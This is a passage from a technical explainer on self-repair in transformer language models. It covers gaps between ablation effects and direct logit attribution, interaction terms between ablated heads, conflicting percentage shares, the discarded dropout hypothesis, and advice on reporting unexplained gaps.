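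Sometimes the effect is real but no larger than in a good control. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested its method on induction heads in eight models other than GPT-2. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding each model's next induction heads in only five. If the selected heads and the next induction heads were equally good, five or more wins out of eight would happen about 36% of the time, so this result gives little reason to think the selected heads are special among induction heads.

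A circuit can also match the size of a response without explaining it. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers measured how far an incomplete circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. The difference was 0.47 at first and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the highest growth scores. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects once the name movers were gone reduced it to 0.18. But holding these heads fixed after the ablation caused a loss of only 0.03 logits, so they can't have done much of the repair, even though adding them gave the closest match to the total response.

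An explanation may hold for one set of prompts and fail on another. *Causal Localization* gives an example from outside the study of self-repair. Its prompts contain different numbers of two symbols, and it looks for heads that carry the effect of those numbers on the model's answer. It chose eight heads for each ordering of the symbols and tested them on the other orderings, scoring how well patching reproduced the effect. The scores ranged from −0.84 to +0.89, where 1 is perfect and a negative score means that patching left a larger error than doing nothing.

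The growth score has a milder version of this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared it with the loss from holding each head fixed, in twelve tests covering four kinds of heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Growth in a head's effect is related to how much repair the head does, but too weakly to identify the responsible head in a new case.

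Finally, a gap may have no single main cause. If fifty components each raise a logit by 0.0026, they add 0.13 in total, and blocking any one of them closes only 2% of the gap. The changes are real, but an explanation based on one component will fail. A better test is to block progressively larger groups and compare each with random groups of the same size, though many small changes may cancel, as they did among the neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied.

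### Why shares of a gap don't add up

Papers often report that a component explains some percentage of a gap. The example head from the exact accounting shows two problems with these percentages. Later components contribute about 0.13 logits of the head's matched gap of 0.25, and the final normalisation contributes the rest.

Suppose that one later head changed by +0.80 and all the other later components together by −0.67. The total is still 0.13, but the head's change is 615% of it. That percentage is correct but useless, because it leaves out changes that are almost as large and have the opposite sign. Reporting the changes in logits avoids the problem.

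Blocking tests have a different problem. Suppose that holding the later heads fixed closes 0.05 of the gap, and that holding the later MLP layers and the final scale fixed also closes 0.05. Doing both leaves nothing downstream that can respond, so together they must close the whole 0.25. The credit depends on which block comes first:

| Order | Closed by blocking later heads | Closed by blocking MLP layers and final scale |
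|---|---|---|
| Later heads first | 0.05 (20%) | 0.20 (80%) |
| MLP layers and final scale first | 0.20 (80%) | 0.05 (20%) |

This happens when each group responds more if the other can't. The later heads' entry in the exact accounting, 0.183, gives them a third share, 73%. All three figures for the later heads are correct, but they measure different things. Averaging the two orders would give each group half, but that is a convention for dividing credit and adds no information about the model.

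### Interaction terms

The 0.15 that neither block closes alone is an interaction. Interactions arise in the same way when an experimenter ablates two heads, $h$ and $k$:

$$A_{hk} = A_h + A_k + I_{hk}$$

Here $A_{hk}$ is the effect of ablating both heads, and $I_{hk}$ is the part of that effect that the two separate effects leave out. With more heads, there is a term for every pair, every group of three and so on. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the single effects and these terms together give the joint effect exactly. The 26 heads of the name-moving circuit have about 67 million such terms, too many to measure one by one.

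The terms can be large. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These sum to 6.19, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they favour the wrong name once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, so replacing their outputs as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

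Interactions can also make ablating components together do more damage than their separate effects would predict. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues studied models where two core neurons carry the true/false signal. At some doses, disturbing both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each one, because when only one is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

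A single head can also interact with the rest of the model. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced the output of the name mover L9H9 with its output from a sentence about unrelated people, the logit difference fell by only 0.294. When they ran the model on the unrelated sentence and restored L9H9's original output, the logit difference rose by 2.575. L9H9 ranks first among all heads by one measure and twelfth by the other. The interaction is the first effect minus the second, or −2.281, and it must be zero if everything after the head responds linearly.

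A negative interaction shows only that the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally, which is not by itself evidence of a backup. The three backup heads that barely respond to the loss of the name movers also have negative interactions, so they must be interacting with something else. An interaction term is another measured discrepancy that needs an explanation, like the gap.

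Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to remove the effect of these interactions from the ranking of heads. They hold randomly chosen later heads at their original outputs, so that those heads can't compensate, and average the results over many choices. The backup name movers outranked the name movers by 0.74 to 0.14 when no heads were held fixed, but the name movers led by 1.16 to 0.60 when later heads were.

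This is good evidence that downstream responses hide the name movers' importance. The result averages over many sets of heads, so it doesn't show which responses do this. Some increase is also unsurprising, because holding everything downstream fixed would leave only a head's direct effect, and the gap would be zero by definition.

### Three percentages with different denominators

Three percentages are well known in the literature on self-repair: 39% for copy suppression from McDougall and colleagues, around 30% for normalisation from Rushing and Nanda, and about 70% for later layers from McGrath and colleagues. They add up to about 139%, which is a reason to doubt that they are separate shares of the same total.

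| Figure | What it counts | Divided by | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | Changes in the direct effects of L10H7 and L11H10 | The net change in all later components' direct effects | GPT-2 Small, name-moving task |
| Around 30% | The normalisation term, limited to between 0 and 100% on each token | The ablated head's direct effect | Single heads in several models, on selected tokens |
| About 70% | Changes in later layers' direct effects | The direct effect of the ablated attention layer | Middle layers of one Chinchilla model |

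Multiplying 39% by 70% would suggest that copy suppression restores 27% of a lost direct effect, but the 39% describes two heads in one small model, and nobody has shown that the same share applies in the Chinchilla model. Comparing the mechanisms would require measuring all of them in logits, on the same heads and prompts.

### The dropout explanation

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which switched off random parts of GPT-2 Small during training, might have produced its backup heads. Researchers have since had to abandon this explanation of self-repair, though they still accept that self-repair occurs.

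If compensation required dropout, a model trained without dropout shouldn't compensate. McGrath and colleagues studied a Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout, including forms that skip whole layers. When they ablated an attention layer, later layers still made up for much of the loss. The researchers say this disproves the dropout hypothesis.

Dropout is not required for backup heads to form, but it may still have made the ones in GPT-2 Small stronger. Testing this would mean training two copies of a model that differ only in dropout and comparing the gap between ablation and direct logit attribution in each. Whatever the result, the measurements on GPT-2 Small and the evidence about which of its heads respond to ablation still stand. Dropout was proposed as an explanation of how training produces backup heads, so its failure leaves open how those heads work once they exist.

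McGrath and colleagues offered a conjecture in its place. The effect surprised them because it seems to waste parameters on protecting the model against damage that never happens in ordinary use. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, might occasionally break a component. Being able to cope with a broken layer would then help during training, even if it doesn't afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it needs further research. They also mention that others have suggested superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, as an explanation.

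Following one model through training would test the natural dropout conjecture better than finding more gaps in finished models, since its rivals all predict those gaps too. If the conjecture is right, components should sometimes fail abruptly, and compensation should become stronger for the kinds of component that fail most often. If compensation is only a by-product of several heads learning similar functions, it should grow as those heads form, whether or not any components fail.

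### Is the gap a result of the wrong unit or baseline?

One objection to this line of research is that an unexplained gap may reflect the experimenter's choices more than the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that "the ablation determines the task". In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that every clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation, and one of the researchers agreed. On this view, a persistent gap may mean that the experimenter used DLA and ablation to answer different questions.

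Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues provide some support for this. They ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of replacing each head's output in the normal run, and again by the effect of restoring it in a run on an altered sentence. The rank correlation was 0.509 when the altered sentence used unrelated names and 0.919 when it only swapped the two names, so changing the baseline removed most of the disagreement.

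However, the closer baseline also hides some of the circuit. The induction head L5H5 ranks second when its output is replaced with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, but it drops out of the top 26 when the two names merely change places. This is probably because the swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same position, so the head's output barely changes. The closer baseline therefore gives better agreement partly because it captures less of the model's computation.

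The choice of unit matters just as much. Direct effects add up across heads when the final scale stays fixed, but ablation effects don't. The matched gap of a pair of heads is therefore

$$G_{hk} = G_h + G_k + I_{hk}$$

For example, suppose an earlier and a later head each add 0.5 to a logit, and the later head doubles its contribution when the earlier one is removed. Zero-ablating the earlier head leaves the logit unchanged, so ablation and direct attribution differ by 0.5. Ablating only the later head lowers the logit by 0.5, which matches its direct attribution. Ablating both lowers the logit by 1.0, which is 0.5 more than the two separate effects combined (an interaction of −0.5). That matches their combined direct attribution, so there is no disagreement if the two heads are treated as one component.

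Treating the two heads as one unit may well be the best description of some name movers and their backups. But the later head still responds to the earlier one within that unit. Combining a head with every component after it would also remove the whole gap except for the normalisation term, whatever the cause. Researchers should therefore choose the unit before measuring the gap, and for a reason that doesn't depend on the gap's size.

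### Reporting a gap without an explanation

A gap with no known cause is still worth publishing, as long as the description doesn't suggest one. "Matched gap" is a safer term than "backup" or "erasure" until a blocking test supports one of those explanations. Readers also need each component's direct effect before and after the ablation, not only the change.

A report on the example head might read as follows, using invented test results. Under mean ablation at the final position, the matched gap was 0.25 logits on 500 new prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.31. Under resample ablation, it was 0.22. Later heads contributed +0.183, later MLP layers −0.050 and the final normalisation +0.117. Holding the two most responsive heads fixed closed 0.04 of the gap, compared with 0.03 for random pairs from the same layers. The cause of the later heads' response is unknown.

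The blocking result belongs in the report even though it is negative. Other researchers can learn from it that the two most obvious candidates don't explain the gap, and that larger groups of heads are the next thing to test.
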